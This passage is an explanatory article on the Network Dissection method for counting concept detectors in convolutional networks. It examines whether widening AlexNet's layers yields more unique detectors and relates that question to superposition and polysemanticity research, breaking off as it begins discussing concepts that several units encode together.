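# Does Widening a Convolutional Network Produce More Concept Detectors? The Network Dissection Experiments and Their Explanations

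## How Network Dissection finds and counts concept detectors

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers and used mostly for images, for instance to sort photographs into categories. A convolutional layer contains a set of learned filters. Each filter slides over the layer's input, which is either the image or the previous layer's output, and computes one number at every position. The number is high where the local pattern matches what the filter responds to and low elsewhere. The grid of numbers that one filter produces for one image is its activation map. A filter and its maps make up one channel, or unit, of the layer, and the number of units in a layer is its width. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with widths of 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256.

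Some units in a convolutional network respond to a recognisable thing, such as table lamps in a network trained to recognise places, or bicycle wheels in one trained to recognise objects. Researchers had found these units by looking at pictures, which is slow when a network has thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this inspection with a calculation that compares every unit with a long list of labelled visual concepts. The researchers then used the method to study what makes units easier to interpret, and one of the things they varied was the network's width. They found that a wider AlexNet contained detectors for more distinct concepts, up to a plateau. This result has several possible explanations, and some of them concern the counting method more than the network, so the details of the count matter.

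A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, such as dogs and staircases. No single word describes such a unit, and an observer can't tell from its activation alone which of its concepts is in the picture.

Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic units. A layer of 256 units has 256 dimensions, so it can represent 256 features without interference if their directions are all at right angles to one another. It can represent more if some directions are not at right angles, but those features then interfere somewhat, and single units tend to take part in several features at once.

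### The labelled concepts

The concepts come from a dataset called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. People had already labelled these images, mostly pixel by pixel, although scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Bau and colleagues added colour labels, which a program assigned to every pixel from a list of eleven common colour names. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives Broden's composition as follows.

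| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | Generated | 59,250 |

To combine the five collections, the researchers merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", blocked 29 synonyms that were too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and kept only labels with at least ten examples. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

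The total is 1,197 concepts, although the six rows of the table add up to 1,376, probably because some words occur in more than one category. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with the method assigns each label a single primary category, the one in which it has the greatest coverage, so a word that appears in two rows would still count as one concept in the scoring.

### From activation map to score

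Scoring starts with a forward pass of every Broden image x through the trained network. The program stores the activation map A_k(x) of every unit k in the layer under study. The network needs no further training and never receives the Broden labels.

Next, each unit gets its own activation threshold T_k. The program pools all the unit's activations, over every position in every image, and sets T_k at the level that only the top 0.5% exceed:

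P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is the unit's activation at a location drawn from the whole dataset. A unit that produces large numbers and one that produces small numbers thus end up on the same footing. Each of them has the same quota of active area, one location in two hundred, and what differs between units is where they spend it.

An activation map is much coarser than the picture (only 13 by 13 at AlexNet's conv5), so the program enlarges it to the resolution of the labels, giving S_k(x). It does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between neighbouring points, and anchors each point of the map at the centre of the image patch it depends on. The match can be off by a few pixels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later and faster version of the code, gives slightly different results because it enlarges the maps differently. The program then turns S_k(x) into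 a yes-or-no mask M_k(x), which marks every pixel where S_k(x) is at least T_k.

What remains is to compare the unit's mask with the region L_c(x) that carries the label of concept c. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU, which people in computer vision use to grade how well one region matches another:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars mean the number of pixels, and both sums run over images. The program divides the total overlap by the total union, which gives one score for the whole dataset rather than an average of the scores for each image.

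The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as c. Photographs from the texture collection, for example, have no object outlines. If one shows a dog in front of brickwork and a dog unit responds to the dog, the response is correct, but without this restriction it would count as an error because nobody had outlined the dog.

Suppose that, across the images included in the calculation, a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, the regions labelled "grass" cover 20,000, and the two overlap in 2,000. Two fifths of the mask lies on grass, and the mask covers one tenth of the grass. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000 / 23,000 ≈ 0.087. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This unit's IoU is more than twice that, so it is a grass detector.

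A cutoff of 0.04 sounds very lax, and by the standards of ordinary image segmentation it is. But the fixed quota of active area holds all the scores down. Take a colour that fills 10% of all pixels in the dataset. Even a unit whose every active pixel lay on that colour could score at most about 0.005 / 0.10 = 0.05, and for a colour that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels no unit could get past 0.04. High scores are possible only for concepts that take up an area of roughly the same size as the quota. Zhou and colleagues single out the bus and airplane units of two much deeper networks, ResNet and DenseNet, as particularly good detectors, and those have an IoU above 0.25. (They also report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks much as it was.)

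### One label per unit

Each unit now has 1,197 scores, and several may exceed 0.04. A unit that responds to grass may also score fairly well on "green" and "field". Bau and colleagues keep only the concept with the highest score, so a unit contributes at most one concept to the count.

This rule and the quota determine how polysemantic units are counted. Suppose the grass unit, with its 2,000 pixels of overlap, instead responded equally to grass and one unrelated concept, so that its overlap with grass fell to 1,000. Its score would be 1,000 / 24,000, or 0.042, just enough to pass. If it responded equally to three unrelated concepts, including grass, the overlap would be about 667 pixels and the score 0.027, and the unit would not count as a detector of anything. A polysemantic unit can therefore be counted as a detector for one of its concepts, with the others unrecorded, or not be counted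 at all. Zhou and colleagues give a real example from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, in which one unit is active on both jets and white ellipsoids, but the count can give it only one label. As they acknowledge, the count also can't register a concept that a group of units represents jointly, because every comparison is between one unit and one concept.

The released code departs from the rule in one place, a sample script for plotting results. The script takes the best label within each of the six categories and counts every one that scores above 0.04. A unit that scores 0.06 on "chequered" and 0.05 on "windowpane" would count once among the textures and once among the objects. It is not clear from the code whether the published charts came from this version of the script, so totals from different sources may not be comparable.

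### Three ways to count

Once every unit has a label and a score, three numbers can summarize a layer: its total detectors, its unique detectors and its unique-detector ratio. Suppose a layer has ten units, of which three detect grass, two detect wheels, one detects cars and one detects stripes. The other three also have a best-matching concept, as every unit does, but they score below 0.04 and so don't count as detectors. The layer has seven total detectors and four unique detectors, one for each distinct concept. Its unique-detector ratio is four divided by ten, or 0.4. The extra grass and wheel units are duplicate detectors, which raise the total but not the number of unique detectors.

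Suppose the width doubles to twenty units, the total number of detectors rises to thirteen, and the number of unique detectors rises to six. The layer has become more interpretable by the first two measures, but the ratio of unique detectors to units has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. Whether a wider layer is "more interpretable" therefore depends on the measure.

Real layers look quite like the toy one. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists, unit by unit, the detectors in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The layer has 102 total detectors and 64 unique detectors, so the ratio of unique detectors to its 256 units is exactly 0.25. Six units have the label "grass", five "tree" and four "road". Of the 64 concepts, 42 belong to a single unit each, and the other 22 share 60 units. The concepts comprise 32 objects, 20 textures, seven scenes, three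 parts, one material ("food") and one colour ("red"). "Skyscraper" counts twice, once as an object and once as a scene.

In bigger networks total and unique detectors drift much further apart. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted only the object category, in the last convolutional layer. AlexNet trained on places had 81 object detectors for 40 different objects, and ResNet had 774 for 84. So ResNet had almost ten times as many object detectors and about twice as many objects. (ResNet is deeper as well as wider, so this is no test of width. The figure of 81 is also well above the 53 object detectors in the MIT CSAIL listing, perhaps because of the script that counts each category separately, or perhaps because the two AlexNets had different training.)

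Zhou and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by its number of unique detectors because, they say, this better captures the diversity and coverage of the concepts that emerge in a network. Their reasoning is sensible, if incomplete. A layer with two hundred grass detectors and no others would score high on total detectors, but few people would call it a rich representation. The ratio has the opposite fault, since it falls with every unit that adds no new concept, even if the layer detects everything a smaller one does.

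Still, the choice of measure changes the ranking. By unique detectors, Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first, then DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. By the ratio, VGG ranks first. They also note that the number of unique detectors might favour large networks, a possible bias that is directly relevant to comparing a narrow layer with a wide one.

### Do people agree with the labels?

An IoU above 0.04 shows only that pixels overlap, so the researchers asked human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether "grass" was a fair description of the unit.

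The human evaluation of Network Dissection's labels started with descriptions from an earlier study, in which three raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and described them in a short phrase. New raters checked those phrases, and the units whose phrases they confirmed, 194 of the 256 in AlexNet's conv5, counted as interpretable. For each of these units, raters then saw fifteen images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The human phrases and Network Dissection's labels appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

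At conv5, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human-written ones. The method did worse in the earlier layers, falling to 37% at conv1, where the raters still accepted 82% of the human-written labels. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units there. The breakdown from Zhou and colleagues shows that the conv5 results also vary a lot by the type of unit.

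| Type of unit at conv5 | Units | Human labels accepted | Method's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

Most of these groups are small, and a difference of five points on 21 scene units means little. The result for textures is harder to dismiss. For example, human raters saw one conv4 unit as a "windows" detector, while the method gave it the texture label "chequered". Texture labels make up 20 of the 64 unique detectors in the MIT CSAIL listing, nearly a third, whereas texture units were only 23 of the 194 in the human check. If raters would reject the listing's texture labels at a similar rate, the number of unique detectors includes a fair number of concepts that a person would not recognise in the unit.

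On the other hand, 71% may be too low for the units that count as detectors. The human check covered 194 conv5 units, but only 102 units are above the cutoff in the listing for what looks like the same kind of network. Unless the two networks differ a great deal, many of the labels that raters saw belonged to units with an IoU below 0.04, and those labels were probably worse. Neither paper reports acceptance separately for units above and below the cutoff.

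The raters also judged something narrower than what IoU measures. Fifteen highly activating images can show that a unit responds to heads when it responds most strongly, but not how many heads it misses or what else activates it at more moderate levels. Zhou and colleagues found this difference when they examined weighted combinations of units. One combination seemed to detect heads quite consistently in its top images but had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

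## The experiments that widened AlexNet

Designers of image classifiers had mostly made their networks deeper, because extra layers improved accuracy. Bau and colleagues note that researchers had explored width less, because adding units to a layer takes a lot of computation and usually improves accuracy only a little. Bau and colleagues tested whether a wider layer would be easier to interpret, even if accuracy did not improve. They call their test preliminary and describe it in two short paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues later added one more network.

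### Tripling the last convolutional layer

After its five convolutional layers, a standard AlexNet has several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. These turn the activation maps of conv5 into a score for each category. Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers and tripled the width of conv5, from 256 units to 768. They then added global average pooling, which reduces each activation map to a single number, its average. One set of learned weights connects the 768 averages directly to the categories. Leaving aside a constant for each category, the score of category c is

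score(c) = Σ w_ck · ā_k

where ā_k is the average activation of unit k, w_ck is the weight between that unit and the category, and the sum runs over all 768 units. They called the network AlexNet-GAP-Wide, after the initials of global average pooling.

The widened AlexNet was trained on Places365, a collection of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene categories such as kitchen, living room and coast. Its top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring category is correct) was about 0.5 percentage points lower than the standard AlexNet's. In a different experiment, Zhou and colleagues report 50.3% for an AlexNet trained on the same collection, so both networks were right about half the time. Although the widened network was no better at classifying scenes, its conv5 layer had many more detectors, both unique and total.

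It is hard to say how many more, because the researchers show the counts only as bars in a chart. In the chart from Bau and colleagues, the axes end at 120 unique detectors and 400 total detectors, so the counts for the 768-unit layer cannot be higher. Plotting programs usually end an axis at the first round number above the tallest bar. If this one did, the layer had more than 100 unique detectors and more than 300 in total, but that is a guess from the axes.

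The 256-unit conv5 layer described in the previous section had 102 total detectors, or 40% of its units. If 40% of 768 units passed the IoU threshold, there would be about 306 detectors. The total may therefore have risen only because the layer had more units, each as likely to be a detector as the original ones.

Tripling the layer's width from 256 to 768 units less than tripled its unique detectors. The 256-unit layer had 64, so proportional growth would have given 192, but the chart only goes up to 120. The ratio of unique detectors to units must therefore have fallen from 0.25 to at most 120/768, or about 0.16. This comparison is rough, because the two layers may differ in training data and in how the researchers counted detectors. The wider layer covers more concepts, but it uses more units for each one.

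### Widening the earlier layers

AlexNet-GAP-Wide widens conv5 from 256 units to 768 but keeps conv4 at 384, so the conv5 units compute their outputs from the same number of maps as before. If those maps lack the information needed to tell a lamp from a candle, adding conv5 units can't recover it.

Zhou and colleagues also built AlexNet-GAP-WideAll, in which they tripled the width of every convolutional layer except conv1. The widths below follow from their description.

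| Network | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | After conv5 | Top-1 accuracy against the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 | Fully connected layers | n/a |
| AlexNet-GAP-Wide | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 768 | Global average pooling | About 0.5 points lower |
| AlexNet-GAP-WideAll | 96 | 768 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 768 | Global average pooling | About 0.5 points higher |

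They report many more unique detectors than in the standard AlexNet, at conv5 for AlexNet-GAP-Wide and at all the convolutional layers for AlexNet-GAP-WideAll. But conv1 still had 96 units, so a gain there could not come from extra units in that layer. They probably meant only the four layers they had widened.

The two wide networks have the same number of conv5 units, but those in AlexNet-GAP-WideAll take input from three times as many conv4 maps. Comparing the two conv5 layers would therefore show whether richer input adds concepts when layer width stays the same, but Zhou and colleagues do not discuss this comparison in the text. Their chart also gives the unique-detector ratio instead of the total detectors shown in the earlier chart. Without a published total for AlexNet-GAP-WideAll, readers cannot work out how many of its units were duplicates.

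On the project's website, Bau and colleagues list results for two "wide architectures", AlexNet-Places365-GAP-Wide and AlexNet-Places365-GAPplus. They also describe two wide networks in their longer account, so GAPplus may well be another name for AlexNet-GAP-WideAll. The site's main page does not explain the name or give counts for either network.

### The plateau

Bau and colleagues also tried 1,024 and 2,048 units at conv5. They report that the number of unique detectors did not increase significantly beyond the number at 768 units. That sentence is their paper's only evidence for the plateau, and Zhou and colleagues repeat it almost unchanged. The charts of the width experiments cover only the standard AlexNet and the networks in the table above. The researchers give no accuracy for the two widest layers and mention no statistical test, so "significantly" probably means "by much". An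 increase from 110 to 118, for example, might not have counted as significant.

Still, the growth must have slowed a great deal. If every tripling of the width added the same number of concepts, the near-tripling from 768 units to 2,048 would have added almost as many as the tripling from 256 to 768. But the researchers describe the earlier gain as "many more" detectors and the later one as not significant.

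A more serious gap is that the total number of detectors is missing for the layers with 1,024 and 2,048 units. The widest layer has 1,280 more units than the 768-unit layer, but they add few or no new concepts. If the extra units duplicate existing detectors, the total number of detectors keeps rising while the number of unique detectors stays flat. If they fall below the IoU threshold, both numbers stay flat. The difference matters for understanding the layer, but the published result is compatible with either case.

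Bau and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the plateau. AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate explanatory factors, the different things in a picture (objects, materials, surroundings) that together account for how it looks. In that case, detecting more concepts would be useful, but the network can't dedicate units to them. Alternatively, only a limited number of separate concepts may help with scene classification. Detecting stoves and water helps a network tell a kitchen from a coast, but beyond some point detecting another concept may not improve its answers, so training would be unlikely to produce a detector for it.

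There is some evidence that the task matters, because the same AlexNet architecture developed different detectors when trained on different tasks. Training on Places365 produced the most unique detectors. Networks that learned from unlabelled data, for instance by solving image jigsaw puzzles or predicting the order of video frames, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. The task therefore influences which concepts get a unit, but scene classification doesn't necessarily run out of useful concepts at the number AlexNet reached. The much deeper ResNet had more unique detectors after training on the same scenes.

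That comparison favours the capacity reading, but "capacity" could mean the depth of the network, the detail in its early layers or the 384 units of conv4, which stayed the same while conv5 grew to 2,048. If conv4 was the bottleneck, widening it should raise the plateau. AlexNet-GAP-WideAll has a wider conv4, but Zhou and colleagues describe it only with 768 units at conv5, so they can't show where its plateau would be. Both readings also assume that the count stopped rising because of the network or its task, but a limit in the list of concepts or in the scoring could produce the same plateau.

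### Width was not the only change

The comparison between the standard AlexNet and AlexNet-GAP-Wide can't isolate the effect of width, because the researchers changed both the width of conv5 and everything after it. They removed the fully connected layers, along with the dropout that the standard network uses there. (Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.) Isolating the effect of width would require a 256-unit AlexNet with global average pooling, and neither paper reports one.

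The missing network matters because the fully connected layers may affect what conv5 learns. A conv5 unit might respond to both beds and buses. In the standard AlexNet, a unit in a later layer can combine its output with other signals to distinguish the two. With pooling, the score for each category is a weighted sum of the pooled conv5 outputs. If the bed-and-bus unit has a positive weight for "bedroom", a bus will also raise the bedroom score unless other units cancel it out. Training might therefore favour conv5 units with a single meaning, whatever the width of the layer. Pooling could also have the opposite effect, since conv5 now has to perform some of the computation that the fully connected layers used to perform.

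Suppose, for illustration, that the standard AlexNet has 64 unique detectors and AlexNet-GAP-Wide has 110. If a 256-unit network with global average pooling had 66, nearly all of the gain would come from width. If it had 95, about two thirds of the gain would come from the change in architecture, and tripling the layer's width would have added only 15 unique detectors.

The researchers ran other experiments that give an idea of how much such side effects can matter. They took an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, and changed one aspect of its training at a time. They kept the architecture the same, with 256 units at conv5.

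When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout, they found more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and top-1 accuracy was 49.2% instead of about 50.0%. Since removing dropout by itself seems to reduce the number of object detectors, it is not a good explanation for any extra ones in AlexNet-GAP-Wide. It could account for some extra texture detectors. The comparison is imperfect because the network trained without dropout kept its fully connected layers and lost only the dropout in them.

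Batch normalization had a larger effect. It rescales each layer's activations during training to keep their average and spread similar, and it usually speeds up training. When the researchers added it to every convolutional layer, accuracy rose slightly, to 50.5%, but they report that interpretability fell significantly. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its representation, which spreads a concept over several units instead of aligning it with one. They do not say whether the wide networks used batch normalization. If those networks did, it probably lowered their counts, so it is unlikely to explain the gain.

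AlexNet-GAP-Wide and the standard AlexNet have accuracies within about half a point of each other, but this doesn't show that they differ only in their number of units. Batch normalization also changed accuracy by only half a point, and it changed the detectors a lot. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same accuracy and very different numbers of detectors for reasons unrelated to width. Accuracy can also change while the convolutional layers stay the same. When Zhou and colleagues reinitialized and retrained only the fully connected layers of an AlexNet, its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9%.

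Chance looks like a smaller problem. A network starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different units. Bau and colleagues trained three more copies of the Places205 network from new random weights and found similar numbers of unique and total detectors. They do not state how much the counts varied, but a lucky start alone is unlikely to explain a gain that they describe as "many more" detectors. This variation matters more for the plateau. If two copies of the same network can differ by five or ten concepts, that difference could easily hide a small real increase between 768 and 2,048 units, and the researchers report no repeated runs at those widths.

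The wide networks' training time is also unknown, because neither paper gives their number of iterations. In the Places205 network, object and part detectors began to emerge at about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, and the baseline network trained for 300,000 iterations. If a 2,048-unit layer needed longer to develop its detectors and the researchers stopped too early, the number of detectors would appear to plateau.

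### Comparisons that keep the pooling fixed

Some of the published comparisons vary the width while keeping the pooling the same, and they support different conclusions. At conv5, the networks with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units appear to differ only in width, and the researchers found no significant increase in unique detectors among them. The large gain at conv5 appears only in the comparison with the standard network, where the layers after conv5 also changed. A sceptic could therefore argue that the gain at conv5 came mostly from removing the fully connected layers and that width contributed little.

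The earlier layers are better evidence that width matters. AlexNet-GAP-Wide and AlexNet-GAP-WideAll both use pooling, but only AlexNet-GAP-WideAll has wider conv2, conv3 and conv4 layers. Zhou and colleagues report gains in those layers for AlexNet-GAP-WideAll, but mention a gain only at conv5 for AlexNet-GAP-Wide. If removing the fully connected layers had raised the count throughout the network, the unwidened layers of AlexNet-GAP-Wide should have gained too. The gains appear where the researchers added units, which suggests that width has an effect of its own.

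This reason is weaker at conv5 than at other layers. Conv5 sits directly before the part of the network that the researchers replaced, so the replacement would affect it most. It also has the most object and part detectors, while colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2. A gain in texture detectors at conv2 is therefore weak evidence that a wider conv5 detects more objects.

Judging by these results, widening a layer probably increases the number of unique detectors in AlexNet, but the size of the increase at conv5 is unknown. The published charts give an upper limit for the effect of width and pooling together, and nobody can subtract the contribution of pooling without the missing 256-unit network. The list of models on Bau and colleagues' website doesn't appear to include that network either.

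Filling the gap would not take a large project by current standards. Researchers would train AlexNets with global average pooling at 256, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 conv5 units, several times each from different random weights, and report both total and unique detectors. The code and the Broden data are public. However, Bau and colleagues updated their methods for a 2020 study of the causal role of individual units. Anyone using the newer code would also have to rescore the original networks, because a difference from the 2017 charts could otherwise come from the change in scoring.

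## The case that wider layers need less superposition

An image classifier can use far more properties of a picture than a 256-unit layer has units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, conclude from this mismatch that a network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of units. A narrow layer therefore packs several features into shared directions, and many of its units respond to mixtures. (A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not Broden has a label for it.)

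Mixed units often fall below the IoU threshold, as the grass unit did when it responded equally to three unrelated concepts. With three times as many units, more features can each have a dedicated unit. Those units respond more selectively, so more of them pass the threshold and count as detectors of distinct concepts.

### A toy model of superposition

Much of the theory comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then to recover them:

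h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the n features, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a set of adjustable constants. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the error

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, or how much a mistake about it costs. The other quantity that matters is sparsity, the probability S that a feature is absent from a given input. When a feature is present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1.

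The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can ignore one feature, or it can store the two as opposites, with h = x₁ − x₂. If b is zero, the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Strengths of 0.8 and 0 give h = 0.8 and outputs of 0.8 and 0, which are correct. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give h = 0.3 and outputs of 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. If each feature is independently absent from 90% of inputs, the two occur together in only 1% of them, so the network can store both and rarely make this error. If both are usually present, the errors are frequent and it's better to ignore one feature.

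Elhage and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between feature benefit and interference. For a version of the model without the ReLU, the error behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the second sum always grows too much for the network to benefit from representing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is present, so two features with opposite directions can share a dimension.

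When the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Visual features are probably sparse too, since most positions in most photographs don't contain, for example, a dog's head.

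However, the toy model doesn't straightforwardly predict that wider layers have less superposition. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features. They report that when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. The number of features per dimension stays the same, so the wider layer has as much superposition as the narrow one. Widening a layer reduces superposition only if the supply of useful features is limited or some features matter more than others.

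### Capacity and width

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network should divide its dimensions among features of unequal importance. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. The numerator measures the size of the feature's own direction, and the denominator adds the interference from every other feature. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two opposites in one dimension have 1/2 each, and the five features of the pentagon have 2/5 each, which adds up to the two dimensions available. In general the total can't exceed the number of dimensions D:

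Σ_i C_i ≤ D

A 256-unit layer has at most 256 dimensions' worth of capacity. In the best allocation, each feature receives capacity until the marginal reduction in error falls to a threshold λ, which is the same for all features. The most important features each get a full dimension because their marginal reduction is still above λ at that point, while the least important get nothing because theirs starts below λ.

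Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network whose units square their inputs. With v_i for the importance of a feature and k for its kurtosis (a number that is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large), the best allocation for k above 3 is

C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, features never share.

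Suppose k is 9 and there are seven features, with the importances in the table. The threshold λ is 8 with two dimensions and 4 with five.

| Importance | Number of features | Capacity of each with 2 dimensions | Capacity of each with 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The number of features with a full dimension rises from one to four, as the argument requires. Three features still share one dimension, so some superposition remains, but these are the minor features that the narrower layer did not represent. At seven dimensions every feature would have its own, and any further dimensions would have nothing to represent. This account can therefore explain both a rise and a plateau, if useful features run out.

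AlexNet's gain was much smaller than this example would suggest. In the example, three extra dimensions gave three more features a dimension of their own. In AlexNet, 512 extra conv5 units added at most 56 unique detectors, or about one for every nine units, by the rough comparison in the previous section. Some of the remaining units may represent features that have no label in Broden. Others may have added capacity without becoming detectors, because a feature's dimension can be spread across several units.

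### Spare dimensions do not align features with units

Capacity stays the same when all the feature directions rotate together. For example, two units can represent one feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another in the direction (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1 and there is no superposition. But both features affect each unit, so neither unit represents just one feature. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotation as another cause of polysemantic units and set it aside. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists rotation and two other causes that don't involve superposition, one of which is that a network may represent features non-linearly.

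A layer could therefore be wide enough for every feature and still contain few detectors, unless something lines the features up with the units. Elhage and colleagues argue that an activation function such as ReLU encourages this alignment, because it acts on each unit separately and so distinguishes the units' directions from other directions in the layer. Convolutional layers have such a function, but the researchers stress that it only encourages alignment and that features often fail to line up. The compressed layer h in their main toy model has no activation function, so the model shows how many features fit into a layer but not which of them get a unit. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found that many detectors depend on the alignment, since rotating the conv5 representation removed them.

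The idea that width gives features their own units is also somewhat circular. Elhage and colleagues think of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. It is a reasonable working definition, but anyone who adopts it can't also count the appearance of dedicated units in wide networks as a discovery about features.

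### Features that share a unit by chance

Two features can also end up on one unit when the layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied a network much like the toy model above, but with at least as many units as features. They added a penalty on activations, which pushes each feature onto a single unit.

The random starting weights connect every feature slightly more strongly to one unit than to the rest. Training strengthens large weights more than small ones, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. The unit with the largest initial weight for a feature therefore tends to become the only one that represents it. If one unit starts with the largest weight for both dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both, even though other units are free.

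With n features and m units, any two features have a 1/m probability of colliding by starting on the same unit. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, that is 4,950/256 = 19.3 collisions at 256 units and 4,950/768 = 6.4 at 768.

In the model that Lecomte and colleagues used, two features that collide can share a unit if one has a positive weight and the other a negative weight, because the ReLU at the output then separates them. If the signs are the same, the features interfere and the unit stops representing at least one of them. About half of the collisions should therefore last, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic units, or 9.8 at 256 units and 3.3 at 768 for the same 100 features. The expected numbers of collisions and polysemantic units are both inversely proportional to width. The researchers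 trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the number of polysemantic units followed their formula, which predicts 64 for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest.

Widening a layer therefore reduces the number of polysemantic units even if the layer already had enough dimensions for its features, but the effect is slow. Features continue to share units by chance until the number of units is roughly the square of the number of features. With 100 features, the formula gives fewer than one polysemantic unit only when the layer has more than 2,500 units.

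We can see how this would affect the number of detectors by randomly assigning 100 features to units at each width Bau and colleagues tried.

| Units | Expected colliding pairs | Units with at least one feature | Features alone on a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 19.3 | 83 | 68 |
| 768 | 6.4 | 94 | 88 |
| 1,024 | 4.8 | 95 | 91 |
| 2,048 | 2.4 | 98 | 95 |

The third column gives the number of unique detectors if a shared unit still passes as a detector for one of its features, and the fourth gives the number if all shared units fail the IoU threshold. Both columns rise and then nearly level off, much as the AlexNet count did, but they level off only because the number of features is fixed at 100. If a wider layer also learned more features, the count would keep rising. Like the capacity account, this one can explain the plateau only by also assuming that useful features run out or that something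 else, such as the 384 units of conv4, limits how many features conv5 can compute.

The gain is also rather small. From 256 to 768 units, the third column rises by 13% and the fourth by 29%. If AlexNet's count rose from 64 to more than 100, an increase of more than 50%, chance collisions would explain only part of the increase.

It is also unclear how well the model applies to AlexNet. Lecomte and colleagues say that their penalty on activations is not very common in practice. Each training input contained exactly one feature, so two features sharing a unit never appeared together. When a reader objected that the result probably depends on this, the researchers agreed but thought the setup was fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The model's use of opposite signs to separate two features doesn't carry over directly, since an AlexNet unit can't have a negative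 output after its ReLU, though the surrounding context might separate them instead. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of the work, reports that noise in the units, as well as the penalty, can produce this kind of sharing.

### Concepts that several units encode together

A concept without a detector may still be present in the layer. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object. They started from the same active regions as Network Dissection, but instead of choosing the best unit for a concept they learned a weight for every unit:

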